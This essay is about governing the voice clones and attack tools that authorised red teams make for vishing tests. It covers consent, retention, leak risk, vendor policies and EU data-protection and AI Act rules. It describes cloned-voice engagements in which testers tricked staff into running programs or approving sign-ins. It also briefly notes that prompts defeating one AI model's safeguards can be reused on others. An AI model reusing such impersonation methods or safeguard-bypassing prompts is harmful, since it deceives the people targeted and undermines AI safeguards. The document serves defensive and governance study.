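# Governing the voice clones and attack tools that authorized red teams build and keep

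## What impersonation testers do and what they keep

A red team is a group of testers who attack an organisation with its permission, to show how a real attacker could succeed. The *red team* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the official American definition, describes a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" to improve the organisation's defences. A penetration test is a more common and usually narrower version of the same service, in which assessors use attackers' methods to get past the security of a system or network.

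Some of this work involves no software. Social engineering means tricking a person into giving up information or access, and vishing is deception by telephone or voice message to obtain access, information or money. Testers were phoning help desks under false names long before AI could help them. AI has added the voice clone, which is a trained model, or a voice profile on a vendor's servers, that produces speech sounding like a particular person. *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026) quotes Jessica Barker, co-founder of the security company Cygenta, as saying that a very convincing clone needs only twelve seconds of audio, or even five. Her figure is a practitioner's remark at a conference, not a measurement, but even if ten times as much audio were needed, one recorded speech by an executive would be enough.

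In the AI industry, "red teaming" can also mean trying to make a model do what its developer forbids. F5's *red teaming* glossary entry includes AI systems and models among the possible targets. The main subject here is firms that use AI to attack organisations, but both kinds of firm accumulate attacks that work more than once. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards is worth trying on another model, and a telephone script that fooled one help desk is worth trying on another.

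### Why clients ask for such tests

McWalters (2026), writing for Google Cloud in *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter*, describes the attack that worries clients. A help-desk agent takes a frantic call from what sounds like a prominent executive who cannot get into an account and has a deal to close. The voice, including its slight impatience, is a clone that criminals built from the executive's keynotes, earnings calls and interviews. McWalters adds that companies make the attack easier when they judge help desks by average call time, because checking a caller's identity then makes an agent look slow.

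The research firm Gartner surveyed 297 chief information security officers or their equivalents between March and May 2026. Gibson (2026), in *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise*, reports that 41% of them knew of at least one incident in the previous twelve months involving a deepfake (synthetic audio or video of a real person) on an employee's audio call, and 36% knew of one on a video call. Older methods remained more common, with 79% reporting an email attack and 58% reporting vishing or its text-message equivalent.

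Hinton (2026) points out in *Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call* that Gartner counted detected attempts together with successes, so the 41% describes exposure rather than loss. It also leaves out every fake that nobody noticed. Gartner's numbers don't show a rise, either. *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (Gartner, 2025) reports 43% for audio and 37% for video, from a survey of 302 security leaders a year earlier. With samples of about 300, the margin of error is five to six points either way, so the results for the two years are statistically indistinguishable.

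Investigators of actual break-ins do report growth in vishing (voice phishing) overall. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts vishing at 11% of initial entry routes in 2025, second to exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) at 32%, while email phishing fell from 14% to 6% in a year. The 11% covers only investigations in which Mandiant could identify the route, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For cloud-related incidents, McWalters puts vishing at 23%. Neither figure separates calls that used cloned voices from other vishing calls.

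Other counts are broader still. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the FBI received 22,364 complaints involving AI that year, with losses of nearly $893 million, but that total includes fake profiles, documents and videos as well as voices. In a survey by Pindrop, which sells deepfake defences, nearly three-quarters of security leaders had encountered or only suspected a deepfake attack (Pogorelec, 2026, *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one*).

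A company cannot learn from these numbers how its own help desk would behave, which is the practical reason to run a test. *CISOs Must Update Incident Response Playbooks for Multimodal Deepfakes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Gartner also recommends simulations, as part of a shift in training from teaching staff to "spot the fake" towards verifying every consequential request. Insurers may add pressure, as Hinton suggests that underwriters ask applicants whether they have rehearsed their plan for an impersonation.

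Some practitioners think the deception is unnecessary. The essay *Don't include social engineering in penetration tests* argues that the valuable results are systemic fixes, such as better monitoring and tighter access, and that a simulation can produce them. The testers choose an employee to play the compromised person, ask their permission in confidence, and proceed as if an attacker had already fooled them. This suits a client who wants to know how far an intruder could get afterwards. It does not show whether a help-desk agent would call the executive back before resetting a password, which is the control that voice cloning challenges.

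### One engagement, from contract to report

NIST's technical guide of September 2008 divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The guide predates commercial voice cloning, but these stages still apply to tests that use cloned voices. For example, a manufacturer might hire a testing firm to find out whether its help desk would reset the finance director's password for a caller who sounds like her.

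During planning, the two companies sign a contract and agree on the rules of engagement, the written terms that cover targets, permitted methods, dates, contacts, data handling and conditions for stopping the test. A bulletin by NIST (2008) describes them as "detailed guidelines and constraints" set before the test starts. According to ISACA's *Planning for Information Security Testing*, the rules also record whether the test is covert. By signing, the manufacturer gives client authorisation, meaning permission to attack its systems and deceive its staff. NIST adds that if another company owns part of the network, that owner must usually consent in writing as well. This requirement does not cover the finance director, who owns no part of the network, and NIST's guide leaves detailed treatment of social engineering out of its scope. Planning also produces sensitive documents that would be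 useful to a criminal: a target list, emergency contacts, and a list of systems too critical to touch.

In discovery, the testers gather employees' names and contact details from the company's website and directories. They also look for recordings of the finance director, perhaps a results presentation or a podcast, and use them to build a voice clone, as security firms have done in real tests. Early calls supply facts for later ones. Rapid7's *This One Time on a Pen Test* (2020) describes an engagement without cloning in which the testers let employees complain about their IT department, then asked which security and remote-access software they used. The testers wrote malicious code to evade that security product, then called staff posing as IT analysts and told them their remote-access program was out of date. By this point in a test that uses cloning, the testing firm holds source recordings,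 a voice clone, call scripts and notes on the client's software.

The attack may take a few minutes. A tester rings the help desk in the finance director's voice and asks for a new password. If the agent agrees, the testers log in, install more tools and use each system they reach to find others. They now have working credentials, the software they used and, if they recorded the call, the agent's voice. NIST recommends logging every command, with the time, tool and target, so that the client can tell the testers from a real intruder, but the log also shows how to repeat the attack.

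The *Post Exploitation* section of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, an industry code of practice, restricts when testers can use the personal data and passwords they come across to get further. The client's acceptable-use policy must state that the client owns the systems and the data on them, and that connecting a machine to the network counts as consent to a search of that machine. The client must also have confirmation that all employees have read and understood the policy. Employees give this consent as part of their job, and it covers what is on the company's machines, so it is hard to apply it to a voice that testers took from a podcast.

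NIST wants the final report to set out which tactics succeeded and which failed. This helps the client's trainers, but it could also help anyone else who obtains the report. NIST warns that details of the network and its weaknesses would give an adversary "a blueprint and roadmap for exploiting the organization's information systems", and it recommends encryption and restricted access. It is much less specific about how long to keep the data, saying that retention requirements vary and that the rules of engagement should set them where an organisation has none. Some clients bar outside testers from accessing any test data once the final report is submitted. In that case, NIST recommends that a qualified employee of the client verify that the data has been erased, which requires more than deleting the files.

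NIST advises teams to maintain a core set of tools, which may include software they wrote themselves, and to keep a standard machine image ready for the next job. Testers should therefore keep their tools but delete the client's data. A voice clone fits neither rule well because it is a tool made from a person's voice. If a vendor hosts the clone, wiping the testers' laptops does not remove it.

### What a leak would do

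Attack assets are anything a test uses or produces that could be used in another attack. The danger of keeping them depends on whether they identify a person, whether they would work against another target, and whether anyone could repair the damage after a leak.

| Attack asset | Identifies a person? | Works against another target? | Repair after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source recordings and voice clone | Yes, the person imitated | Yes, anyone who knows the voice | None for the voice itself |
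| Recording of the deceived employee | Yes | Yes, as material for a new clone | None for the voice itself |
| Target list | Yes | Mainly the same client | Partial, as people change roles and numbers |
| Call script | Not once the names are out | Yes, with small changes | Weak, since each company must warn its own staff |
| Stolen credentials | Usually, the account holder | Only where the holder reused the password | The client changes them |
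| Notes on the client's network | Rarely | Rarely | The client fixes the weaknesses, often slowly |
| Attack software | No | Yes | Defenders learn to detect it, until someone alters it |
| Exploit | No | Yes, wherever the flaw remains | The maker issues a fix and users install it |

A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that has no fix yet, so users have to wait for the software's maker, who can eventually close it. Defenders can also learn to recognise stolen tools, as they did after the theft from the security firm FireEye. The finance director, however, cannot replace her voice. Her employer can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, as Gartner already advises, but her bank, her relatives and her next employer would still recognise her voice.

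If a few seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice, a criminal generally gains little by stealing the testers' clone of a finance director who speaks in public, because he can make his own from the same podcast. The clone is more dangerous when it has already worked and is stored with a script and the direct numbers of the people who believed it. For a payroll clerk or an IT technician with no recordings online, the clone is dangerous even alone, because the testers' file may be the only usable sample of that person's voice outside their own circle.

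### Whose interests are at stake

The client wants a realistic test, which usually means a secret one, and may want to keep the recordings for training.

The impersonated person is the individual whose voice, face or identity the testers imitate. Personal consent is that person's agreement to the use, and it is separate from client authorisation. The difference is easy to miss when an impersonated finance director also signs the contract, but it is clear when the testers clone a technician who has never heard of the test. The impersonated person gains little from the exercise and has the strongest interest in having the clone destroyed.

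Employees cannot agree to a specific test call beforehand without spoiling the test. NIST recognises that targeting individuals can embarrass them, and says organisations should use the results to improve security and "not to single out individuals". Archibald and Renaud (2019), writing on penetration tests aimed at staff, treat trust between people as part of human nature, which employers cannot remove, though they can make staff more aware of attackers' techniques. On that view, a help-desk agent who believed a familiar voice has exposed a weakness in the procedure, and it would be unwise for the testing firm to keep a recording with the agent's name on it.

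The questions for any engagement, then, are who consented, what the firm kept, how it could leak, and who decided that the firm could hold it. Leaks can have ordinary causes. NIST warned testers about laptops in unlocked cars and hotel rooms, and a dishonest employee or a break-in at a voice-cloning vendor could also cause a leak.

Several bodies can decide who may hold attack assets. Sellers of offensive tools use a vendor licence, a private contract that lets a vetted customer use the product. Governments can require a state licence to export a tool or practise an activity. AI companies run verification programmes to check security professionals before relaxing a model's safeguards for them. Exploit brokers, which buy exploits from the people who find them and resell them mostly to governments, choose their own customers. Where none of these applies, the decision falls to the client, whom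 NIST advises to vet outside testers for skill, experience and integrity. But the client vets a firm only for its own test, and the firm keeps its toolkit for later tests with other clients.

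## Three tests that cloned an employee's voice

The firms that write about cloned-voice tests usually sell them, so the published accounts are mostly of tests that worked. Three accounts still give enough detail to follow one person's voice through an engagement. They come from the security companies Mandiant and NCC Group and from Rob Shapland, who attacks companies' systems at their request. All three describe work for clients who had asked for a test, but they are much less clear about whether the people whose voices the testers used had agreed to it.

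### Mandiant's call from the boss

Astranova and Issa (2024), in *Whose Voice Is It Anyway?*, describe an exercise that Mandiant's red team ran for an unnamed client in late 2023 to get into the client's internal network. The testers trained a voice clone of a member of the client's security team to "a passable level of realism". They gathered job titles, locations and phone numbers, and picked employees who would probably recognise the voice and had useful access. They then rang these employees over the internet with a false caller number.

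At first the testers reached voicemail. The first person to answer, a security administrator who reported to the impersonated person, said "Hey boss, what's up?" The caller said something was wrong with the VPN, the software that connects staff to the company network from outside. The client's VPN supplier had recently had a global outage, which made the story easy to believe. The administrator bypassed browser and Windows warnings and ran the testers' program, and the exercise ended there.

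Astranova and Issa write that the exercise began with "obtaining client consent" and that, after reviewing the cover story, "the client provided explicit permission to use their voice for this exercise." "Their" is ambiguous. If the client is the company, the permission was client authorisation to use an employee's voice, and the employee may or may not have known. But the impersonated person managed people in the security team and could well have been the contact who reviewed the cover story, in which case the permission was personal consent. Nothing else in the account shows which reading is correct.

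Astranova and Issa also do not explain where the audio came from, which matters because a client can hand over meeting recordings that no outsider could find. They do not mention what happened to the clone afterwards, though the team may have deleted it the next day.

The same article describes a technique used by real attackers that would raise another consent problem if testers copied it. An attacker calls an administrator while posing as the help desk, records the replies, and uses the recording to clone the administrator's voice for the next call. Attackers can also train clones on voicemails and meeting recordings found on a compromised machine. A red team that did either would be impersonating someone new partway through a test, and it could not ask for that person's consent without revealing itself. The rules of engagement would therefore have to forbid both techniques or limit them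 to people who had agreed beforehand.

### NCC Group's real-time system

*Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake)*, by Alobera, López and Lasa, describes a system they developed at NCC Group. The company published the work on 30 September 2025 under the heading *Voice Impersonation and DeepFake Vishing in Realtime*. When they began, most cloning tools could not support a natural telephone conversation. A caller could play prepared sentences, which failed as soon as the other person asked an unexpected question, or type replies for the computer to speak, which caused an odd delay. NCC's system converts a consultant's speech into the target's voice as the consultant talks.

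The NCC researchers trained a model in a few hours from minutes of public recordings. They found corporate blogs and social media to be practical sources of recordings of senior staff. The finished model is a file, so testers can easily copy it to any other computer, including a rented cloud server, to make the call. After a test, copies could remain on the training machine, the caller's machine and the cloud server, and a firm that promises an executive it will delete her voice clone has to find all of them.

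Alobera and colleagues withhold the design and implementation details that would help an attacker. They write that it "would not be responsible" to disclose everything, although they expect that some criminals have already developed the same techniques. They do not discuss how NCC stores or deletes its models of particular people's voices.

They explicitly mention consent in one place, when describing a public demonstration. They imitated Siân John, who "kindly agreed to lend her voice", and made the impersonated person's phone number appear on the recipient's screen "with their consent". They still took the samples of John's voice from public sources, so her agreement did not make the demonstration less realistic.

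According to the paper, NCC had "already delivered many jobs" for clients using these techniques. In those jobs, its testers obtained confidential information and persuaded staff to reset passwords and change email addresses. The researchers do not state whether each person impersonated in the client work agreed. TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Mount Vishing Attacks With Real-Time Voice Cloning* opens with the results against real organisations and later repeats the sentence about consent to use the phone number, so a reader could easily conclude that the consent covered the client work too. NCC may well have asked everyone concerned, but its paper reports consent only for the demonstration.

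### Shapland's call about a sign-in prompt

In TechTarget's *Real-world AI voice cloning attack*, Shapland describes a job for a large business that asked him to break into a senior leader's email account. Old data breaches had exposed a password that the leader had apparently reused across several accounts, and it worked when Shapland tried it. To complete the sign-in, the leader still had to enter a two-digit number at a prompt on their phone.

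Shapland decided to ring him posing as a member of the company's IT team. He looked up the team's members and found a 60-minute YouTube video of a conference talk by one of its senior leaders. He cloned the leader's voice from the soundtrack with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service that has its own terms on whose voices customers may clone. On the phone, he said internal maintenance had caused the prompt and asked the target to enter the number. The target did so, which gave Shapland access to the email and shared files of someone who had been at the company for 15 years.

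The business had asked for the attack, so it clearly authorised the break-in. Shapland does not say whether the speaker in the video consented, or whether the clone and the audio were deleted. A short article for security managers could easily leave out a signed consent form, so the omission is not evidence that he lacked one.

The client chose the target, but Shapland chose the voice after searching the internet for a suitable member of the IT team. Shapland's account also does not mention reviewing the cover story with the client before using the voice, a step that Mandiant took. If a client approves "social engineering" in general terms and the testers later pick a person to imitate, even the client may not know whose voice they are using.

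### How much the cloned voice contributed

None of these accounts includes a comparison call in an ordinary voice, so they cannot show how much of the success was due to cloning. The Mandiant administrator answered the phone with "Hey boss", presumably before the caller had spoken, which suggests that the false number had already convinced the administrator that the boss was calling. In Shapland's test, the prompt appeared on the target's phone just as the caller was ready to explain it, which would have helped any plausible caller. Shapland does not say whether the target knew the IT leader's voice. The lack of a comparison affects the argument over consent, because a firm that wants to use someone's voice without asking should at least be able to show that the test needs it.

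Research on listeners helps a little. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can hear that a scam call is synthetic. It used four opening scripts, about bank fraud, tax, a lottery and a television prize. Human speakers and commercial synthetic voices each delivered every script twice, once calmly and once urgently, with the same "uhs" and "ums" written in. This made 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Twenty-two adults in the United States labelled each clip as AI, human or unsure.

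The participants were right in 132 of 352 judgments (37.5%). Bhatti and colleagues call this worse than chance, but they counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so 50% is not the right comparison. A listener who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed at random otherwise would also average 37.5%. Their other measure, d′, is more informative because it compares how often listeners said "AI" to synthetic clips and to human ones. It was near zero, so listeners could hardly tell the two apart. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips, though in some cases fewer than half of the listeners chose it. Participants who had taken security-awareness training did about as badly as the rest.

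The result is only a rough guide because the test used so few listeners and clips, and people did better in a larger experiment. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) reports that 529 English- and Mandarin-speaking listeners classified real and fake speech correctly 73% of the time. That is still too low for a help desk to rely on, and *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved the listeners' performance only slightly.

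Bhatti and colleagues used stock voices unfamiliar to the listeners. Their study suggests that an invented voice can pass for a human being, but it cannot show whether a clone will pass for a particular boss. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* cites a 2025 experiment with clones of more than 200 speakers, in which listeners took the clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, found clones less convincing. They played pairs of recordings of 100 public figures to 1,290 listeners. When a pair contained someone's real voice and its clone, listeners answered 41% of the time that two different people were talking. Listeners in such experiments compare two recordings, while an employee on the phone compares a voice with a memory and may already have seen the boss's number on the screen.

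The security consultancy JUMPSEC ran a more realistic test, cloning its own executives' faces and voices for live video calls to colleagues. JUMPSEC's *Project Havoc* (2026) reports that the calls deceived some colleagues but failed with people who had known the executive closely for more than a year, because the personality and mannerisms were wrong. JUMPSEC does not give the number of calls, so this is a practitioner's impression. It fits the distinction in Canham's *Deepfake Social Engineering* between impersonating a stranger, someone familiar such as a co-worker, and someone close such as a friend or relative. A cloned voice should help most in impersonating a co-worker, whom the employee knows well enough to trust but may not know well enough to notice the wrong mannerisms.

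### Whether asking spoils the test

Testers who rely on client authorisation alone have a precedent in simulated phishing, where organisations send their staff fake emails without asking each person first. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) studied such emails at a company under a waiver of informed consent, on the grounds that people who expect a deception change their behaviour. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) answered concerns about consent by pointing out that the organisation already ran these exercises regularly as part of its security practice.

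Both arguments concern the people who receive the deception, and warning them would spoil the test. But the finance director whose voice is cloned does not take the call, so telling her about it changes nothing for the help-desk agent unless she talks. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) defends some deception in security research, but says that no amount is justified if "bystanding" users would suffer significant harm. The impersonated person resembles a bystander more than a research subject, because the test examines somebody else's behaviour.

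Direct evidence also shows that a test can work after the impersonated person has agreed. *The Rapid Evolution of AI Voice Cloning and its Implications for Cybersecurity*, from the penetration-testing company NetSPI, describes an engagement in which a manager at the client's help desk consented and let the testers record a short conversation. They cloned his voice and left voicemails asking several employees to review a security ticket on a website. One employee entered a username and password on the testers' fake page.

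Testers can get permission to clone a voice and then use only material an attacker could find. NetSPI's clean recording was arguably better than what a criminal would have had. But JUMPSEC's executives also agreed to be cloned, and JUMPSEC worked from about ten minutes of their public audio and some still images, much as NCC did for its demonstration.

Secrecy is the more serious objection. An employee who doubts the call may ring the real person to check, and if that person knows about the test, they might warn colleagues or give a strange answer. The testers can reduce this risk by not telling the person the date or the targets. They can also ask the person to answer any such call truthfully ("I didn't ring you"), as a real victim of impersonation would. Adaptive Security's *Deepfake Awareness Training Scenarios* (2026) similarly recommends that a company tell its whole workforce that it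 runs simulations, but not disclose the timing or details.

Not telling the impersonated person about the test also creates risks. A finance director who learns that somebody is using her voice to obtain passwords can reasonably treat it as a crime, and she may call the police or have the company shut down systems. Occasionally the client will want to test this reaction, but even then she could agree months ahead to an exercise at an unspecified time.

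### Public recordings and duties to the company

A public recording does not give a red team permission to clone the speaker's voice. Asking for personal consent may seem pointless when anyone could clone the IT leader in Shapland's test from the YouTube video, and the video's availability does make a leak of the clone less harmful. But Doppel, a security company, warns about in-house synthetic media: "Consent to appear in a corporate video does not extend to a rendered clone." Doppel has services to sell, but the distinction holds. Conference speakers choose their words and audience, and they lose both choices when a red team uses a clone to mislead their colleagues.

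Canham recalls that the US Drug Enforcement Administration used the likeness of a woman named Sondra Arquiett in a fake Facebook profile, for official purposes but without her knowledge. She sued in 2014, and the agency settled for $134,000. The settlement set no legal precedent, and a police operation differs from a test that ends with a debriefing. But Arquiett's complaint was about the use of her identity, which a good purpose does not address.

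The argument from executives' duties is better. Staff follow a chief financial officer's instructions because of her office, which belongs to the company. JUMPSEC found that seniority helped persuade the colleagues who complied. A company may reasonably test whether staff obey a call "from the CFO" without checking it, and may expect its CFO to support the test. On this view, her voice is part of the job, like her signature on the annual report.

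The comparison fails because she keeps using her voice after she leaves the job. The company can authorise testers to use her title, but they could do that in any voice. Her duty to the company may oblige her to take a request for her voice seriously, but the company still has to ask. The argument is even weaker for lower-ranking employees. An IT technician, for example, has no comparable authority for the company to use and never accepted the public role that comes with an executive post.

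### Whether an employee can refuse

Personal consent means little if people are afraid to refuse. JUMPSEC attributes part of its success to employees' reluctance to push back on direct requests from senior people. The same reluctance will affect a junior employee whose manager asks to clone her voice for a security test. A chief executive who commissions the test can easily refuse to have their own voice cloned. How easily a middle manager, such as the one at NetSPI's client, can refuse depends on who asks and how, and NetSPI does not describe that conversation.

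Some simple arrangements would make it easier for an employee to refuse. Somebody outside her reporting line could make the request, preferably to several candidates, and the testing firm could tell the client only who had agreed. She should also be able to withdraw later. Most of all, the testers need an acceptable alternative, because an employee who knows that the project depends on her will find it hard to say no.

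A volunteer is often a good alternative. If the client wants to know whether a familiar voice can get staff to break the rule about calling back, any willing colleague they know will do, as long as the request fits that colleague's job. A volunteer would probably have worked for Shapland, who needed only a believable member of the IT team.

An invented voice suits other tests. Help-desk agents at a large company may never have heard the finance director speak, so testers can use her title with a synthetic voice that belongs to nobody. Findings by Bhatti and colleagues suggest that the agents would struggle to recognise the voice as artificial. Canham cites the Robin Sage exercise of 2010, in which a fictitious woman approached security and defence professionals online for 28 days and obtained sensitive information from several of them.

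Some tests only work with a particular person's voice. Mandiant's team chose its targets because they were likely to recognise one particular voice, so using a stranger's would have tested something else. If only one person can authorise a certain payment and she refuses to have her voice cloned, the client has to give up that scenario. The loss is tolerable because the company can require a call-back for such payments without first proving that its staff would fall for a clone.

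### What simulation vendors require

NetSPI, JUMPSEC, Adaptive Security and Whalemate all sell these exercises and have published their own consent rules. Whalemate offers staged requests from a cloned executive, and its *Deepfake* sets out the conditions on the page that advertises the service.

| Vendor | Who has to agree | If that person refuses | What happens to the clone or clip |
|---|---|---|---|
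| NetSPI | The individual, explicitly | No clone | Not stated |
| JUMPSEC | For its own exercise, the executives; for red-team work, "appropriate permissions" in line with company policies | Not stated | Not stated |
| Whalemate | The person or their representative, before production | No production | Destroyed or archived under an agreed rule |
| Adaptive Security | The executive in writing, together with security, legal and privacy staff and the executive's representative | A fictional executive, a licensed actor or a clearly synthetic avatar | The consent form names the storage location and a deletion date |

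Adaptive Security's rule is the most demanding. The form also has to specify the media, the audience, the duration and the way to withdraw, so an executive would know what she was agreeing to. But the rule is advice to companies that run exercises, and publishing it does not show that customers follow it. Adaptive Security also gives a commercial reason for care, warning that a company can lose more in trust from an exercise than it gains in security.

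The other rules are looser. Whalemate accepts consent from a "representative". For a chief executive this might be a personal lawyer, but if the employer's legal department can fill the role, the rule effectively requires only the client's authorisation. JUMPSEC's "appropriate permissions" could likewise mean the company's permission, even though its own executives agreed in person. NetSPI's wording is clearest about whose consent counts, but its tool can also work from audio that testers obtain through "brief social engineering interactions". Unless the person agrees before such a call, the firm will have tricked someone into supplying the sample before it asks for permission to clone the voice.

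Deletion promises also depend on suppliers. Doppel warns that vendor agreements routinely let vendors keep copies of uploaded data after the contract ends. If a testing firm promises to delete a clone from a supplier's servers by a certain date, its contract with that supplier needs the same date. The consent form is the natural place to set how long the firm may keep a voice clone.

Larger training companies describe a more automated process. In KnowBe4's *Personalized Deepfake Training*, the client's administrator chooses a leader, uploads a short video and audio sample, and selects a scenario. Hoxhunt, in *Experience the Deepfake Attack From the Admin's View*, offers to recreate an executive's likeness and voice for a simulated meeting with recipients the client selects. Keepnet has the test team select the executive and gather public data. These product descriptions don't show whether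 the person being cloned consents, but they do show how much can depend on one administrator, who may be several levels below that person.

KnowBe4 guards against that administrator by limiting customers to preset scenarios. Its *Unmasking the Deepfake Threat* explains that the company did not want "any mischievous admins being too creative". The restriction protects the leader in a way that a signature alone would not, since somebody who has agreed to be cloned may still object to what the clone says. It is easier to apply to a training video than to a live call, where the tester has to improvise. The closest equivalent for a live test is a list of forbidden subjects, such as NetSPI's ban on threats of job loss and family emergencies. The impersonated person could add to that list before agreeing.

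## What the law says about cloning a voice for a test

Suppose that the finance director from the earlier example works in Chicago, and that the firm testing her company's help desks has offices there and in Munich. In late 2026 the firm's Chicago office downloads one of her results presentations from YouTube and trains a voice clone on it. Consultants in Munich use the clone to call the company's German help desk, and consultants in Chicago use it to call another in Nashville, Tennessee. The company has signed the contract and the rules of engagement, but nobody has asked the finance director for permission.

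The company can give the testers signed permission to log in to its own systems, but that permission provides much less legal cover for cloning a voice. The privacy, likeness and telephone rules that apply to these calls contain no general exemption for security testing, and most of them depend on the consent of the finance director or the person who answers the phone. The calls to Munich are the hardest to defend because EU law now requires anyone who uses a deepfake professionally to disclose it to the listener.

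### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the handling of information about identifiable living people. It applies to what the testing firm does through its Munich office, even if the person recorded lives in Chicago or the recordings are already public. It also applies to the clone, so the firm cannot treat the clone as ordinary software. A December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gave a model fine-tuned to mimic one person's voice as an example of an AI model that contains personal data.

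Anyone who processes personal data needs one of the regulation's six lawful bases. Consent is one of them, but people must give it freely, and the Board's guidance is that employees can rarely refuse an employer without fear of the consequences. The guidance accepts exceptions where refusing would have no adverse consequences for the employee. A finance director could perhaps show that she had a real choice, but a junior technician would find that harder, even if someone outside his reporting line made the request. Either could withdraw consent later, and the firm would then have to stop processing the data.

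The more likely basis is "legitimate interests", which does not require consent. The firm must identify a legitimate interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the person concerned. The first step is easy because the regulation's preamble recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, but necessity is harder to show. If the firm can answer the client's question with a volunteer's voice or the tester's own, it does not need the finance director's. A firm that has never made comparison calls in an ordinary voice would struggle to persuade a regulator that a clone was necessary. The balance also depends on what the person could reasonably expect, and an executive who presents quarterly results does not expect a stranger to use her voice to get passwords from her colleagues.

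A firm that relies on legitimate interests normally has to tell the finance director as well. If it got her data from someone or somewhere else, it has at most a month to inform her, unless doing so would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. That exception is hard to apply here, because telling her does not warn the help desk. She can then object, and the firm must stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. A firm that follows these rules will have to talk to her anyway, so it may as well ask her before it starts.

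The help-desk agents also have rights, because the test produces data about each agent's actions. The firm collects this data directly from them, so it must give them notice at the time of collection, with no exception for secrecy. The most practical way to do this is a staff privacy notice that mentions simulated attacks without giving dates or details.

Voice data can also belong to a specially protected category. The GDPR defines biometric data as data produced by specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. An ordinary recording does not meet this definition, but a trained clone of the finance director's voice arguably does, because technical processing has captured what makes the voice hers. Article 9 bans processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone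 unless an exception applies. The testers want to imitate the finance director, not identify her, so the ban probably does not apply to a call that a human agent answers.

The answer could change if the help desk used software that recognises callers by voice, because the testers would then be producing speech to make a machine identify the speaker as her. No EU court appears to have decided how Article 9 applies to either kind of call. If Article 9 did apply, legitimate interests would no longer be enough, and the firm would in practice need her explicit consent. The firm could not easily rely on the exception for data that a person has manifestly made public, since she published a speech and not a model of her voice.

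Under the GDPR, the firm may keep the clone only for as long as its purpose requires, which normally means until the client has accepted the report or until an agreed retest. The regulation does not set a number of days. Keeping the clone because it might be useful for another client would be a new purpose and would need its own justification. The finance director can also demand erasure of every copy once the firm no longer needs the data.

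The manufacturer cannot consent for her. Its need for a realistic test is one of the interests to be weighed. If it helps decide why and how the firm uses her voice, it also becomes a "controller" and shares the legal responsibility.

### The EU's duty to disclose a deepfake

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required a "deployer", meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes, to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), adopted two weeks before the duty took effect, are the most detailed official reading of it. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But on the Commission's reading, a covert call to the Munich help desk in the finance director's cloned voice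 cannot comply.

Late changes to the Act did not postpone this duty. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved several other deadlines. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extra time for labelling covers the makers of systems that generate synthetic content, not those who use them to produce deepfakes. The European Commission's official web page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) still gave 2 August as the starting date after an update on 5 November.

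#### Whether the call is a deepfake

Under the Act, a deepfake is an image, audio or video made or altered with AI that resembles "existing" people, things, places or events and that a person would wrongly take for authentic or truthful. A cloned voice on the phone fits this definition. The European Commission's examples include a podcast with its presenters' cloned voices and a synthetic video of a chief executive congratulating employees, so content made for a company's own staff counts. The deployer need not intend to mislead anyone. The Act requires disclosure of AI-written text only if someone publishes it to inform the public, but sets no such limit for deepfakes, so it is hard to argue that a private phone call falls outside the rule.

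The Commission also reads the word "existing" widely, so that it is enough if the simulated person "can plausibly exist". On this reading, a synthetic voice that belongs to nobody would also be a deepfake. Testers can avoid the problem of personal consent by using an invented voice, but they would still have to disclose it. This interpretation strains the meaning of the word, and a court could reject it. A tester who imitates the finance director without software is outside the definition, because the content has to come from AI.

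#### Whether a later or earlier notice is enough

The listener must receive the disclosure by the time they first hear the cloned voice, in a form they can notice and understand without special tools, so a debriefing the next day is too late and an inaudible watermark does not meet the requirement.

The testers have a better argument if they warn staff earlier, because the European Commission allows deployers to inform people before the first exposure. The manufacturer might announce in January that some calls during the year will use cloned voices. But the duty applies to each output and to each person who hears it, and information that the listener could easily miss is not clear enough. A general announcement would not tell the agent which call was fake. The testers could also argue that staff who have heard the announcement no longer expect voices to be authentic, so the call is not a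 deepfake. The Commission does consider what the audience expects, but a test would measure nothing if nobody could mistake the voice for a real one. No court appears to have ruled on such an announcement.

#### Why the exceptions do not fit

Deployers need not disclose a deepfake if the law authorises its use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences. The European Commission expects this authorisation to come from an EU or national law that clearly specifies the purposes and circumstances of the permitted use and protects the rights of third parties, so it may not be enough for testers to say that their work prevents fraud. The exception can cover public authorities other than the police, but a contract between two companies does not count as a law. EU rules require some banks to undergo attack tests, but that requirement does not obviously authorise undisclosed deepfakes.

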